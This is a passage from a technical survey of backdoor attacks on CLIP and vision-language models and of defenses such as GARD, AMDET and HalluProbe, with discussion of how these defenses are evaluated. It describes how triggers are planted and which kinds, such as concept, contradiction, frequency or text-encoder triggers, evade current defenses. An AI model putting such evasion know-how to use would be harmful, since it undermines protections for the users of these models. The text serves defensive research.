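An attack's success can vary between uses even when the trigger is in the image. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a plain patch worked 99.92% of the time in zero-shot classification and 53.38% in retrieval. After a repair with PAR, dual-embedding BadCLIP worked 19.59% of the time in classification and 99.34% in retrieval. Singh and colleagues found a much smaller gap for the same attack and architecture, with 18.2% in classification and 27.1% in retrieval.

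### What an image-only defense would miss

Xiang and colleagues did not test any defenses, so the following is inference from how the attacks and defenses work.

A defense that repairs only the image encoder should have almost no effect on BadTextTower. At best, such a repair produces a clean image encoder, and in the swap test, pairing a clean image encoder with the poisoned text encoder still gave a hijack rate of 99.1%.

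Detection has a similar problem. BadTextTower's image encoder is the same as the original apart from tiny numerical differences, and ordinary captions still work. A search that changes images and compares them with ordinary captions should therefore find about what it would find in a clean model. This applies to InverTune and to the search by Jindal and colleagues, even though that search detects prompt BadCLIP. The defense by Wang and colleagues also looks for weaknesses only by changing images. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy define a CLIP backdoor as a visual trigger that shifts the image embedding, which excludes BadTextTower.

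PAR and CleanCLIP have a better chance because they change both encoders. But nobody has reported testing them on BadTextTower, and they may fail against it, since ToxicTextCLIP survives CleanCLIP.

Some users could avoid a backdoor in the text encoder without a new defense. Those who need only image embeddings can discard the text encoder. Those with a modified copy of OpenAI's model could restore the original text encoder, which reduced the hijack rate to 0.1% in the swap test. Restoring it works only if the image encoder still matches the original text encoder, and it isn't an option for a model trained from scratch, which has no earlier text encoder to restore.

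## Defenses meant to work for any trigger

Most of the defenses described so far miss some kind of trigger, so several research teams have tried to build defenses that don't depend on the trigger. They often call these defenses "trigger-agnostic", which can mean either that the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or that the defense works for any trigger. Neural Cleanse meets the first condition but not the second, because its mask penalty favors small triggers.

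The main recent example for CLIP is GARD (Gradient-Guided Adversarial Representation Defense), by Wang and colleagues. The defender has a backdoored model and 20,000 clean, labeled ImageNet photographs, 20 from each class, but doesn't know the trigger or the target and has none of the poisoned data.

### How GARD works

InverTune failed in the banana experiment because it first had to guess the target. GARD searches, without guessing a target, for changes that move a photograph's embedding as far as possible in any direction, and then trains the encoder to ignore them.

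It runs two searches for each photograph x. The global probe looks for a faint change δ to the whole image:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le 8/255}\;\big[1-\cos\big(I(x+\delta),I(x)\big)\big].$$

The local probe looks for a patch p of 32 by 32 pixels. Write x ← p for the photograph with the patch pasted over its center:

$$\max_{p}\;\big[1-\cos\big(I(x\leftarrow p),I(x)\big)\big].$$

The global probe can make small changes to every pixel, while the local probe can completely change the pixels in 2% of the image. Both take six optimization steps. The idea is that a backdoor makes the encoder unusually sensitive to changes that resemble the trigger, so a search for the largest shift will tend to find such changes.

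GARD then updates the model to undo the shifts. For a batch of N photographs, let x_j^g and x_j^p be the versions of photograph j that the global and local probes produced. The realignment loss for either probe q is

$$\mathcal{L}_q=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[1-\cos\big(I(x_j^q),\,\mathrm{sg}[I(x_j)]\big)\Big],\qquad q\in\{g,p\},$$

and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_g+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_p.$$

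The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that training treats the clean embedding as a constant. Otherwise, the model could lower the loss by moving the clean embedding toward the disturbed one. The CLIP loss uses captions such as "a photo of a dog" to keep images and text matched. GARD alternates between probing and updating for ten passes through the data, which takes 42.5 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

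Wang and colleagues tested GARD on six attacks and two CLIP architectures, and the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 1% in all 12 cases. Clean accuracy dropped by at most 2.5 points on ViT-B/32 but by up to 6.2 points on ResNet-50. If we allow an ASR of up to 1% and an accuracy loss of up to 3 points, GARD meets both limits for all six attacks on ViT-B/32 but for only two on ResNet-50.

### Two probes for two kinds of trigger

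Before repairing the models, Wang and colleagues ran both probes on ones backdoored with BadVision (a global trigger) and dual-embedding BadCLIP (a patch), each with "mushroom" as the target. The table shows how much each probe raised the average probability of "mushroom" compared with a random change of the same kind, and where "mushroom" ranked among the 1,000 classes by increase in probability.

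| Attack | Global probe | Local probe |
|---|---|---|
| BadVision | 30.61 points (1st) | 0.03 points (218th) |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 0.11 points (147th) | 3.43 points (1st) |

BadCLIP's trigger covers 16 by 16 pixels in the bottom right corner, while the probe was four times as large and in the center. A probe can therefore expose a backdoor without matching the trigger's size or position, but here it had to change the image in the same way as the trigger.

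The strongest evidence comes from an ablation, in which Wang and colleagues left out parts of GARD and repeated the repair.

| Losses used in the repair | ASR, dual-embedding BadCLIP | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 99.94% | 99.56% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.90% | 73.87% |
| CLIP loss and global probe | 99.84% | 0.97% |
| CLIP loss and local probe | 0.31% | 36.63% |
| All three (GARD) | 0.82% | 0.63% |

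GARD's global probe nearly eliminates BadVision but does nothing against BadCLIP. The local probe eliminates BadCLIP and also roughly halves BadVision's attack success rate compared with using the CLIP loss alone. If GARD had only the global probe, testing it on BadVision alone would have made it look nearly perfect and missed its failure against BadCLIP.

A comparison with ordinary adversarial training supports this. That method also trains the model on the most harmful faint changes to the whole image but has no patch probe. On ResNet-50, it reduced the ASR to 0.01% for a blended trigger and 0.20% for SIG, but left it at 54.03% for a plain patch and 76.58% for BadCLIP.

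GARD covers a wide range of triggers because it combines two families, faint global changes and patches. It is trigger-agnostic in that the defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but the choice of probes still assumes something about what triggers look like. That assumption is fairly loose, since GARD removed the blended and SIG triggers, which change pixels by much more than 8/255, and BadEncoder's white square, which is larger than the patch probe. The ASR for BadVision also stayed below 1% with limits on the global probe from 2/255 to 16/255. The size of the patch probe mattered more. A probe of 16 by 16 pixels, the same size as BadCLIP's trigger, left an ASR of 6.64%, while larger probes left less than 1%.

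All six test attacks add a pattern or a patch to the image, and none uses a warp, color shift, concept or trigger word. GARD improves on CleanCLIP by computing its perturbations instead of taking them from a fixed list, but someone still has to decide which kinds of change to search for.

### Attacks designed against GARD

Wang and colleagues also tested two adaptive attacks in which the attacker knows how GARD works, including its settings. In the first, the attacker simulates the repair during the attack's training and tries to keep the backdoor working afterward. In the second, the attacker tries to make the backdoored model less sensitive to GARD's probes, so that they reveal little to correct.

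| Attack | Adaptation | ASR before GARD | ASR after GARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | simulated repair | 99.58% | 0.01% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | evading the probes | 97.01% | 0.09% |
| BadVision | simulated repair | 99.84% | 0.76% |
| BadVision | evading the probes | 99.77% | 0.06% |

GARD withstood both attacks, which is encouraging, but the tests were limited. The simulated repair consisted of two updates at a time, while a full run of GARD has about 3,100, so the attacker prepared for only a small part of the repair. Both attacks also kept the original type of trigger. The tests did not include an attacker who knows that GARD searches for patches and faint global changes and therefore chooses a trigger that is neither.

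### The need for clean data

GARD uses far fewer images than most fine-tuning defenses, but it needs nearly all of the 20,000 to remove BadVision.

| Clean images | ASR, dual-embedding BadCLIP | ASR, BadVision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.62% | 87.59% |
| 5,000 | 3.75% | 61.10% |
| 10,000 | 2.10% | 15.91% |
| 20,000 | 0.82% | 0.63% |

The images also have to be clean. Wang and colleagues added a few images with BadCLIP's trigger to the defender's data and labeled them as the target class.

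| Poisoned images added to 20,000 clean ones | ASR after GARD |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82% |
| 1 | 19.03% |
| 2 | 68.68% |
| 5 | 83.08% |
| 20 | 98.80% |

Two poisoned images in 20,000 were enough to preserve most of the backdoor. Clean accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so the defender would have had no warning. The backdoor survived partly because the target class has only 20 clean photographs, so a single poisoned image is a noticeable share of its examples. GARD also treats every image in the set as a correct reference. It trains the model to keep the triggered image's embedding where it is, while the CLIP loss connects that image to the target caption.

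Removing the target class from the data did no harm, and the attack success rate was only 0.03%. Doing so would also remove any poisoned images labeled as the target, but the defender doesn't know which class to remove. A defender could feasibly check 20,000 images by hand, which is much easier than checking the hundreds of thousands of pairs that some other defenses use. Wang and colleagues ran the contamination test only on BadCLIP.

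### Repulsive prompt tuning

In *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) observed that CLIP's image embeddings change a lot under small disturbances of any kind, including noise, blur and color changes. The embeddings of an encoder trained only to classify ImageNet change much less. They attribute the difference to the many features CLIP learns from web data that are irrelevant to any particular task. Their defense tries to make the model ignore these features, and the trigger along with them, without searching for perturbations.

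The method leaves the original weights unchanged and adds learned vectors, called visual prompts, to the inputs of the encoder's later layers. Write c_d(x) for the image representation in layer d with the prompts and c_d⁰(x) for the one in the backdoored model without them. For each image, the method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\frac{2}{M}\sum_{d}\cos\big(c_d(x),c_d^0(x)\big),$$

where the sum covers the M layers affected by the prompts. The first term is the ordinary classification loss on labeled images. The second pushes the representations away from their old values. Together they should preserve only the features that help to classify the images. PAR also moves a model away from its poisoned state, but it changes all the weights and stops pushing at a threshold.

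By tuning 0.27% of the parameters on 16 labeled photographs per class, the method reduced the ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP from 99.83% to 2.76% and slightly raised clean accuracy. (The abstract reports a fall "from 89.70% to 2.76%", but 89.70% is the ASR that remained after CleanCLIP.) Tuning the prompts without the repelling term left an ASR of 98.14%, so that term is essential. The method reduced the ASR of the other five attacks, which included a warp, a trigger that differs from image to image and a dual-key trigger, to 0.11% or less.

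This is a broader range of triggers than in GARD's tests. The method requires no assumption about a trigger's shape, only that the trigger is useless for the task. A patch doesn't help to tell a cat from a dog, but some concepts are useful. Water, for example, helps to recognize boats, so the tuning may preserve it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their defense may not fully stop new attacks that don't use traditional triggers.

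Removing features can also make the model less useful on unfamiliar images. Zhang and colleagues tuned the model on ImageNet and tested it on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers often mislabel. Accuracy fell from 30.80% to 16.84%, and the BadCLIP attack still succeeded 12.84% of the time.

### AMDET and text triggers

The two defenses above examine or change only the image encoder. AMDET, a detector introduced in *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), examines the text encoder instead. The defender has the model's weights but knows nothing about its training data, the trigger, the target or the intended use.

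A text encoder splits a caption into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token its own embedding x_i. AMDET relies on the average similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j).$$

This average is typically around 0.8 in captions that contain a trigger, clearly higher than in ordinary captions. The difference comes from the attention mechanism, which lets each token take in information from earlier ones. Normally most of the attention goes to the marker at the start of the text. In a backdoored encoder, attention shifts to the trigger, so the other tokens all take on the trigger's meaning and become alike.

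AMDET searches for an input with this effect. Trying every phrase is impractical because the number of phrases grows exponentially with length. AMDET therefore optimizes a single embedding and inserts it at the start of ordinary captions, much as TIJO adds a vector to image features instead of searching for a real patch. The search also finds strong triggers in OpenAI's original CLIP, where nobody is known to have planted any. AMDET filters these out by examining how the loss changes around each solution.

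In tests on 3,600 models with three architectures, AMDET had an F1 score of 89.90%. F1 combines the share of flagged models that are backdoored with the share of backdoored models that the method flags. A scan takes about five minutes.

AMDET needs no knowledge of the trigger, but it assumes that the trigger is a fixed piece of text that turns any caption into the target. A trigger that works only with certain captions might not fit this assumption. BadTextTower, for example, attaches its trigger word to captions about cars. AMDET also doesn't check the image encoder for backdoors, so a defender would have to combine it with a defense such as GARD, which would again widen coverage by adding one more family of triggers.

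### HalluProbe and the words a model invents

A defense for a model that describes images can look for the target instead of the trigger, as BAIT does for text-only models. Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, start from the idea that poisoned training makes a model more inclined to use the target word even when no trigger is present. A clear photograph normally hides this tendency, so they make the photograph hard to see:

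1. HalluProbe takes 100 ordinary photographs and adds heavy noise to a copy of each.
2. The model describes each photograph, but HalluProbe changes how it chooses words. If a word's score is a with the clear image and b with the noisy one, the new score is 2b − a. This favors words that the model prefers when it can't see well.
3. The model writes a second description with the opposite adjustment, which favors words that the clear image supports.
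4. HalluProbe collects the words that appear only in the first description and pools them over all the photographs.
5. It subtracts the share of the second most common word in the pool from the share of the most common one, and flags the model if the difference exceeds 0.023.

For example, suppose a photograph shows a skier. "Skier" scores 10 with the clear image and 5 with the noisy one, while "dog" scores 3 and 6. The adjusted scores are 0 for "skier" and 9 for "dog", so the model describes a dog on skis. A clean model also invents things, but they vary from picture to picture. If "dog" makes up 6% of the pooled words and the next most common word 2.5%, the difference is 0.035 and HalluProbe flags the model. (These numbers are invented, but in one of the paper's examples a backdoored model really did describe a skier as a dog.)

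Guo and colleagues tested six attacks on three models, using 24 backdoored and 24 clean copies for each combination. HalluProbe classified between 87.5% and 97.9% of the copies correctly. It also worked when they replaced the pair "person" and "dog" with five other pairs, such as "cat" and "horse". They set the threshold using separate models with a known patch backdoor and then left it unchanged.

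HalluProbe assumes almost nothing about the trigger but makes a fairly strong assumption about the target, which has to be a word that the model overuses. The tested attacks replaced the name of one object with another. One attack planted three target words at once, and detection still worked because one of them dominated. But a backdoor that makes a model refuse to answer, like one in the BackdoorVLM benchmark, has no target object for the model to overuse. Guo and colleagues also exclude attacks that leave the training labels correct, which they discuss but don't test. HalluProbe also can't be used on CLIP alone, because CLIP doesn't generate text.

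### Triggers with no added pattern

These defenses have the most difficulty with triggers that add no separate pattern to an image or caption. Hu and colleagues showed with C²Attack that a concept such as water can be a trigger in CLIP. Most later work concerns models that write text.

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that require control of training. In the first, a model adds a fixed phrase to its caption whenever a photograph clearly shows a chosen object, such as a dog. The attacker does not alter the photograph. In the second, a model stops naming cats correctly, although its training data for the attack contained no examples about cats. This attack suppressed the word "cat" 98.9% of the time on COCO, the largest of three datasets, but only 34.1% of the time on the smallest.

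A trigger can also be a contradiction between image and text. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced BadSem, an attack in which a question that mentions a red curtain activates the backdoor if the curtain in the image is white, but not if it is red. Unlike with a dual-key trigger, neither input contains anything unusual that TIJO could search for. A user could also activate the backdoor by getting a color wrong.

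The attacker only has to poison the data. With 50 poisoned examples added to 5,000 clean ones, an object mismatch in the question still worked for 89% to 96% of test items in two of the models. These rates are somewhat generous, because Zhong and colleagues count an item as a success if any of several mismatches activates the backdoor. The attack doesn't transfer directly to CLIP's encoders, because each processes only either the image or the text.

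Color triggers shift the colors of the whole image, and Guo and colleagues included one in their tests. An image can also be broken down into waves of different lengths, and the frequency trigger in *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) changes the strength of some of them. The resulting pixel changes are spread over the image, barely visible and different for each image.

The table shows which defenses the researchers tested on these triggers.

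| Trigger | Attack success | Defense tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the photograph (Shen and colleagues) | 95.8–100% | cleaning the image with an autoencoder | attack still worked |
| Contradiction (Zhong and colleagues) | 91–100% | warning in the system prompt; fine-tuning on 500 clean examples | both failed |
| Color shift (Guo and colleagues) | 89–90% | HalluProbe | flagged 61 of 72 backdoored models |
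| Frequency change (Prodhan and colleagues) | 98.4–99.8% | Spectral Signatures | AUROC of 0.463 and 0.485, about the same as guessing |

The first and last rows are for image captioning. In question answering, the frequency trigger's success rate ranged from 79.6% to 99.6%, depending on the model.

These tests are much weaker than the attacks' success rates might suggest. The autoencoder was always unlikely to stop a concept trigger, because compressing and rebuilding an image can destroy a faint pattern but is supposed to keep objects recognizable. The fine-tuning set in the second row was also small. The color test is the most informative because it compares six detectors. HalluProbe classified 87.5% to 89.6% of the models correctly, while the other five classified 48% to 77% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Several of those five had performed well on patches.

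The published tests of GARD, repulsive prompt tuning and AMDET include none of these four triggers, so we can only infer how well the defenses would work against them. The results would probably differ by trigger. GARD may well handle the frequency trigger, which resembles the global changes it searches for. Repulsive prompt tuning made embeddings more stable under color changes, so it may weaken a color trigger. HalluProbe might detect the first attack by Shen and colleagues, since the inserted phrase is always the same, but probably not the second, which has no fixed replacement for "cat".

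Concept triggers in CLIP are the hardest case for GARD's probes. Suppose a backdoored encoder places photographs with water near the captions for "boat". A photograph of a duck on a lake already contains the trigger, and GARD treats its embedding as the correct reference. The realignment loss therefore does not move it away from "boat".

Clean data could help against a concept trigger because it may contain many examples that contradict the backdoor, such as ducks on water labeled as ducks. It can't help against a patch in this way, because it never shows the attacker's patch with a true caption. The CLIP loss in GARD and the classification loss in repulsive prompt tuning both use the labels in clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning might therefore do more against a concept trigger than either of GARD's probes, if the defender's data contains enough examples of the concept outside the target class.

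## How defenses are tested and what the scores show

GARD's scores don't show how well it would defend against a concept trigger such as water, because its tests didn't include one. Every score in this field is similarly limited by the attacks, model, clean data and defense settings the researchers chose.

### What researchers usually test

Abad and colleagues read 183 papers on backdoor defenses and recorded how each one tested its method. All but two appeared at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025.

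A typical paper uses three datasets and one to five attacks. More than 73% of the papers use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% use ImageNet. BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, are the most common attacks. The review lists SIG as the newest of the five most common attacks and dates it to 2021, but Barni and colleagues published it in 2019. Few papers test clean-label attacks or triggers that are hard to see.

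Only 9 of the 183 papers report how stealthy their test attacks are. The omission matters because a trigger can be hidden in one respect and obvious in another. The warp in WaNet is hard to see in the image but leaves clear traces in the model's internal representations. Adap-Blend, an attack by Qi and colleagues, is visible in the image but hard to find in the representations. A detector that examines representations could pass every test with attacks like WaNet and still miss Adap-Blend. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that are stealthy in different ways over adding more of the same kind.

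About 58% of the papers in the review consider an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This contradicts the review's introduction, which states that researchers "almost never" test defenses this way. But the count doesn't measure how good the adaptive attacks were. In the adaptive attack on PAR, for example, Singh and colleagues poisoned a repaired model again but did nothing to make the backdoor itself harder to remove.

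Many papers also leave out basic measurements. About 65% of papers at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. ASR alone can be misleading. When Sun and colleagues removed the part of InverTune's loss that preserves the model's normal behavior, ASR fell to 0.004%, but clean accuracy fell to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give.

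### Results by trigger type

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, covering 15 defenses, five attacks, four architectures and three datasets. They used every defense's default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some defenses look worse than they are.

The type of trigger, whether a patch, a blended pattern or a warp, made little difference on MNIST but a great deal on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, two defenses, PDB and NAD, reduced the ASR of simple patches and overlays to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. In PDB, the defender plants a harmless backdoor during training to counteract the attacker's. NAD trains the model to imitate a copy that the defender has fine-tuned on clean data.

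No defense did well against Narcissus, a clean-label attack. Without a defense, Narcissus succeeded about 69% of the time on average over the four architectures, and clean accuracy was about 80%. Trap and Replace, which tries to confine the backdoor to a part of the network that the defender then replaces, offered the best compromise. It reduced the attack's success rate to about 22%, but clean accuracy fell to about 53%. AIBD and Metasift achieved the lowest attack success rates, but their clean accuracy was below 10%.

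Such results can only be interpreted alongside the attack success rate (ASR) without a defense. On ImageNet, Narcissus succeeded at most 1.72% of the time even with no defense, so a low ASR after a defense wouldn't show that the defense worked. On CIFAR-100, Blended succeeded 99.46% of the time on a ViT-B/16 model but only 37% to 51% of the time on the other three architectures. An ASR of 30% after a defense would be a large improvement on the ViT but a small one on the others. Abad and colleagues note that many papers don't report this baseline.

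A defense that handles difficult attacks can still fail on easy ones. Incompatibility Clustering, which filters the training data, still let the plain BadNets patch attack reach an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. Results also change with the dataset. Metasift severely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 but was the only defense that worked well on ImageNet. There, it kept the ASR to at most 0.7% against a patch, a blended pattern and a warp, with a clean accuracy of about 71%.

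Abad and colleagues recommend combining general and specialized defenses. They write that in many industrial settings, defenses tailored to one application are often more reliable. Their experiments did not test this claim, but it is plausible. PatchSearch, for example, removed nearly all of a patch backdoor and lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points. A user who has good reason to expect only patches would give up little by choosing it.

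### Average and worst case

Wang and colleagues tested GARD and several earlier defenses on the same backdoored models. Their results for ViT-B/32 show how much one test attack can affect a summary. The last four rows are calculated from the ASRs above them.

| Attack | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch (BadNets) | 31.46% | 41.16% | 6.10% | 0.10% |
| Blended | 0.12% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 0.01% |
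| SIG | 7.96% | 43.16% | 9.91% | 0.88% |
| BadEncoder | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.49% | 0.05% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 77.48% | 19.59% | 4.70% | 0.82% |
| BadVision | 18.35% | 11.81% | 55.70% | 0.63% |
| Mean without BadVision | 23.41% | 20.81% | 4.64% | 0.37% |
| Worst without BadVision | 77.48% | 43.16% | 9.91% | 0.88% |
| Mean of all six | 22.57% | 19.31% | 13.15% | 0.42% |
| Worst of all six | 77.48% | 43.16% | 55.70% | 0.88% |

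InverTune looks dependable only when BadVision is excluded, with a mean of 4.64% and no result above 10%. Including BadVision nearly triples its mean and raises its worst result to 55.70%. It also slightly lowers the means of CleanCLIP and PAR, which handle BadVision better than the average attack, and hardly changes GARD's results.

The mean and the worst case also rank the defenses differently. Over all six attacks, InverTune has a lower mean ASR than PAR but a higher worst-case ASR. The order changes again if defenses are ranked by how many attacks they hold to an ASR of 10% or less. GARD holds all six to that level, InverTune five, CleanCLIP three and PAR two, although PAR beats CleanCLIP on both the mean and the worst case.

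For security, the worst case is usually the more relevant figure because the attacker chooses the trigger. Suppose that an attacker facing InverTune uses BadVision with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other five attacks at random. The expected success rate, in percent, is

$$55.70\,p+4.64\,(1-p).$$

Taking the mean over all six attacks corresponds to p = 1/6, which would be reasonable if the attacker chose among them with equal probability. But an attacker who knows the defense can set p to 1. A user with evidence of how likely each attack is could use those probabilities instead, though the makeup of a test suite doesn't provide that evidence.

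A mean is also easy to improve without improving the defense. If we added four attacks to the test and InverTune averaged 4.64% on them, its mean over all ten would fall to 9.7%. Adding attacks can't lower the worst result, which would still be BadVision's 55.70% success rate.

Even a defense's worst-case ASR can depend heavily on the architecture. PAR's highest ASR over the same six attacks was 2.50% on ResNet-50 and 43.16% on ViT-B/32, although on ResNet-50 it lowered clean accuracy by up to 10 points. InverTune's highest ASR on ResNet-50 was 33.45%, again for BadVision.

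### The same defense in different tests

The comparison above comes from the paper that proposed GARD. Other teams have tested some of the same defenses and got very different results. Here is the ASR of dual-embedding BadCLIP on ViT-B/32 in three papers that each propose one of the defenses.

| Tested by | No defense | CleanCLIP | PAR | InverTune | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues (PAR) | 95.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% | – | – |
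| Sun and colleagues (InverTune) | 99.23% | 79.36% | 76.37% | 0.17% | – |
| Wang and colleagues (GARD) | 99.94% | 77.48% | 19.59% | 4.70% | 0.82% |

The ASR after PAR is about 19% or 76%, depending on who tested it. CleanCLIP and PAR both work fairly well in the top row and both fail in the middle row. In the bottom row, only CleanCLIP fails. Each paper's own defense has the lowest ASR in its row.

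Newer defenses may well be better, and researchers usually know how to get the best out of their own method, so this doesn't mean that anyone cheated. But the settings clearly matter. PAR has to move the model far from its poisoned state, and Singh and colleagues start training with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵. Wang and colleagues followed Sun and colleagues in using a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a sixth as high. The lower rate wasn't arbitrary, since Sun and colleagues had reported that the original settings did not reproduce PAR's published performance in their setup. But because both groups used it, it can't explain why Sun and colleagues measured 76.37% and Wang and colleagues only 19.59%.

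Attacks with the same name can also differ between papers. For the plain patch on the same architecture, PAR left an ASR of 0.1% in its original tests and 41.16% in the tests by Wang and colleagues. The original tests used a patch of random noise in a random position, while Wang and colleagues used a yellow square that was always in the bottom right corner. The learning rates differed too, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the patch.

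A defense can also work much better for one target than for another. Sun and colleagues found that on ResNet-50, BadCLIP's ASR after PAR was 11.72% when the target was "ski", 17.65% for "banana" and 36.07% for "lemon". Before PAR, the ASR was between 97% and 99% for all three. Each model also had its own trigger pattern, so the target may not be the only cause of the difference.

Results vary between runs of the same experiment. Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times for each defense. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but ASR fluctuated considerably for more than half of them. Singh and colleagues ran PAR three times on the striped patch and got a mean ASR of 42.4% with a standard deviation of 6.1 points. They call this variation marginal, and it is small compared with the roughly 20-point gap between PAR and CleanCLIP, which scored 62.3%, but it could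 reverse the order of two defenses only a few points apart.

### Clean data as part of the threat model

In their main comparison, Wang and colleagues gave each defense a different set of clean data. CleanCLIP and PAR had 500,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, InverTune had 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and GARD had 20,000. They then gave all the defenses GARD's 20,000 photographs, each with a simple caption naming its class. The table shows how ASR changed for PAR and InverTune.

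| Attack | PAR, 500,000 pairs | PAR, 20,000 photographs | InverTune, 50,000 photographs | InverTune, 20,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain patch | 41.16% | 97.95% | 6.10% | 7.91% |
| Blended | 0.08% | 0.11% | 1.98% | 2.59% |
| SIG | 43.16% | 80.07% | 9.91% | 9.63% |
| BadEncoder | 0.07% | 25.71% | 0.49% | 7.12% |
| Dual-embedding BadCLIP | 19.59% | 99.86% | 4.70% | 4.19% |
| BadVision | 11.81% | 77.71% | 55.70% | 52.16% |

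With the smaller dataset, PAR does almost nothing against the plain patch or BadCLIP, but it still removes Blended. Someone who tested only Blended would conclude that PAR needs very little data.

A claim that PAR removes a backdoor is therefore incomplete unless it states what data PAR needs. A company with 500,000 trusted captioned images and a hobbyist with 20,000 labeled photographs have different threat models, even if they face the same attacker. This comparison favors GARD for the hobbyist. It is weaker evidence about which defense is better for the company, because GARD was not tested with 500,000 pairs.

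The new test also changed several things at once. It used photographs from a different source and class names instead of natural captions. PAR also made only about 3,100 updates to the model instead of 78,000, assuming the batch size and the number of passes through the data stayed the same, as they appear to have. Some of the failure might disappear with more passes or a higher learning rate.

PAR's original tests do support the general finding. On ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues tested smaller numbers of clean pairs from the same source. The ASR of the striped patch rose from 42.4% with 250,000 pairs to 56.0% with 100,000 and 76.8% with 50,000. The ASR of blended stripes was again much less sensitive, rising from 0.1% to 0.5% and then 13.4%.

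Defenses also differ in how clean the data must be. GARD lost most of its effect against BadCLIP when 2 of about 20,000 photographs were poisoned. Singh and colleagues tested PAR at twice that rate, adding 50 poisoned images to its 250,000 clean pairs, and it still reduced the ASR of blended stripes from 95.6% to 10.7%. The comparison is rough because the attacks and architectures differed, but it suggests that a defender with a large, unchecked dataset might prefer PAR, despite GARD's better scores on clean data.

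### What a sound test reports

Anyone testing a restricted defense should first state the restriction precisely enough for readers to tell which attacks it covers. "Minimal attacker assumptions" is too vague to settle whether a faint global trigger is included. A clearer restriction would be "patches of up to 5% of the image, with the backdoor in the image encoder," which excludes such a trigger.

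The test can then start with one attack that fits the restriction and change one property at a time. Suppose the starting attack on this hypothetical defense uses a 16-by-16-pixel patch of noise in a 224-by-224-pixel image, with "banana" as the target.

| Single change | Inside the restriction? | What a higher ASR would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Noise becomes stripes | yes | The defense depends on the pattern |
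| "Banana" becomes "lemon" | yes | The defense depends on the target |
| Patch grows to 48 by 48 pixels (4.6% of the image) | yes | The stated size limit is too generous |
| Patch grows to 64 by 64 pixels (8.2%) | no | Protection ends near the stated limit |
| Patch becomes a faint global perturbation | no | The defense needs a local trigger |
| Patch becomes a word in the caption | no | The defense doesn't protect the text input |

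A failure in one of the first three rows would refute the claim, while a failure in any other row would only show which attacks require another defense. Each changed attack also needs its own baseline without a defense, because the change alone might make the attack weaker or stronger.

Most comparisons in this field change several properties at once. Two good exceptions are the test in which Singh and colleagues replaced noise with stripes and the run in which Wang and colleagues gave InverTune the correct label.

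Adaptive attacks should test a defense both within its restricted threat model and just outside it. To test the defense's claim, an attack would use only small patches and try to make the backdoor survive. A second attack would look for the most effective trigger just outside the restriction, which measures how much a user risks by relying on the defense alone. The adaptive attacks on GARD all stayed within the restriction.

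Researchers should also test a defense on models without a backdoor, since users rarely know whether a model has one. Most of the papers Abad and colleagues reviewed do not discuss this case. When Abad and colleagues ran defenses at default settings on clean CIFAR-100 models, accuracy fell from an average of about 80% without a defense to 71.6% with PDB, 55.3% with Trap and Replace, and 3.6% with AIBD.

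For a detector, the equivalent drawback is false alarms. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, and a detector catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of the clean models. It will flag 95 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only 16% of its alarms will be correct. A test with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models would hide this problem.

Users also need to know how much data a defense requires, where that data comes from, how clean it must be, what access to the model the defense needs, and how much computing time it takes. Only about 5% of the reviewed papers report computing time. Papers are most helpful when they show how ASR and clean accuracy change as the data shrinks, as Singh and colleagues did for PAR. Repeated runs and equal tuning effort for every defense would make comparisons fairer.

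Researchers should test every use for which they recommend the repaired model, and mark a use as not applicable if the trigger can't reach the model through it. For chatbots, *BackdoorVLM* provides 12 attacks, with triggers in the image, the text or both. The attacks have five kinds of goal, including making the model refuse to answer, add harmful content to an answer or describe the image falsely.

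An attack's success against a defended CLIP model in one task is a poor guide to its success in another. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the plain patch's ASR after PAR was 41.16% in classification but only 0.76% in retrieval, while BadCLIP's was far higher in retrieval than in classification. GARD kept ASR below 3% for all six attacks in retrieval, although the model's normal retrieval score fell by up to 7.7 points. However, Wang and colleagues ran GARD with 20,000 captioned pairs for retrieval instead of ImageNet photographs, so its classification and retrieval scores come from different repaired models.
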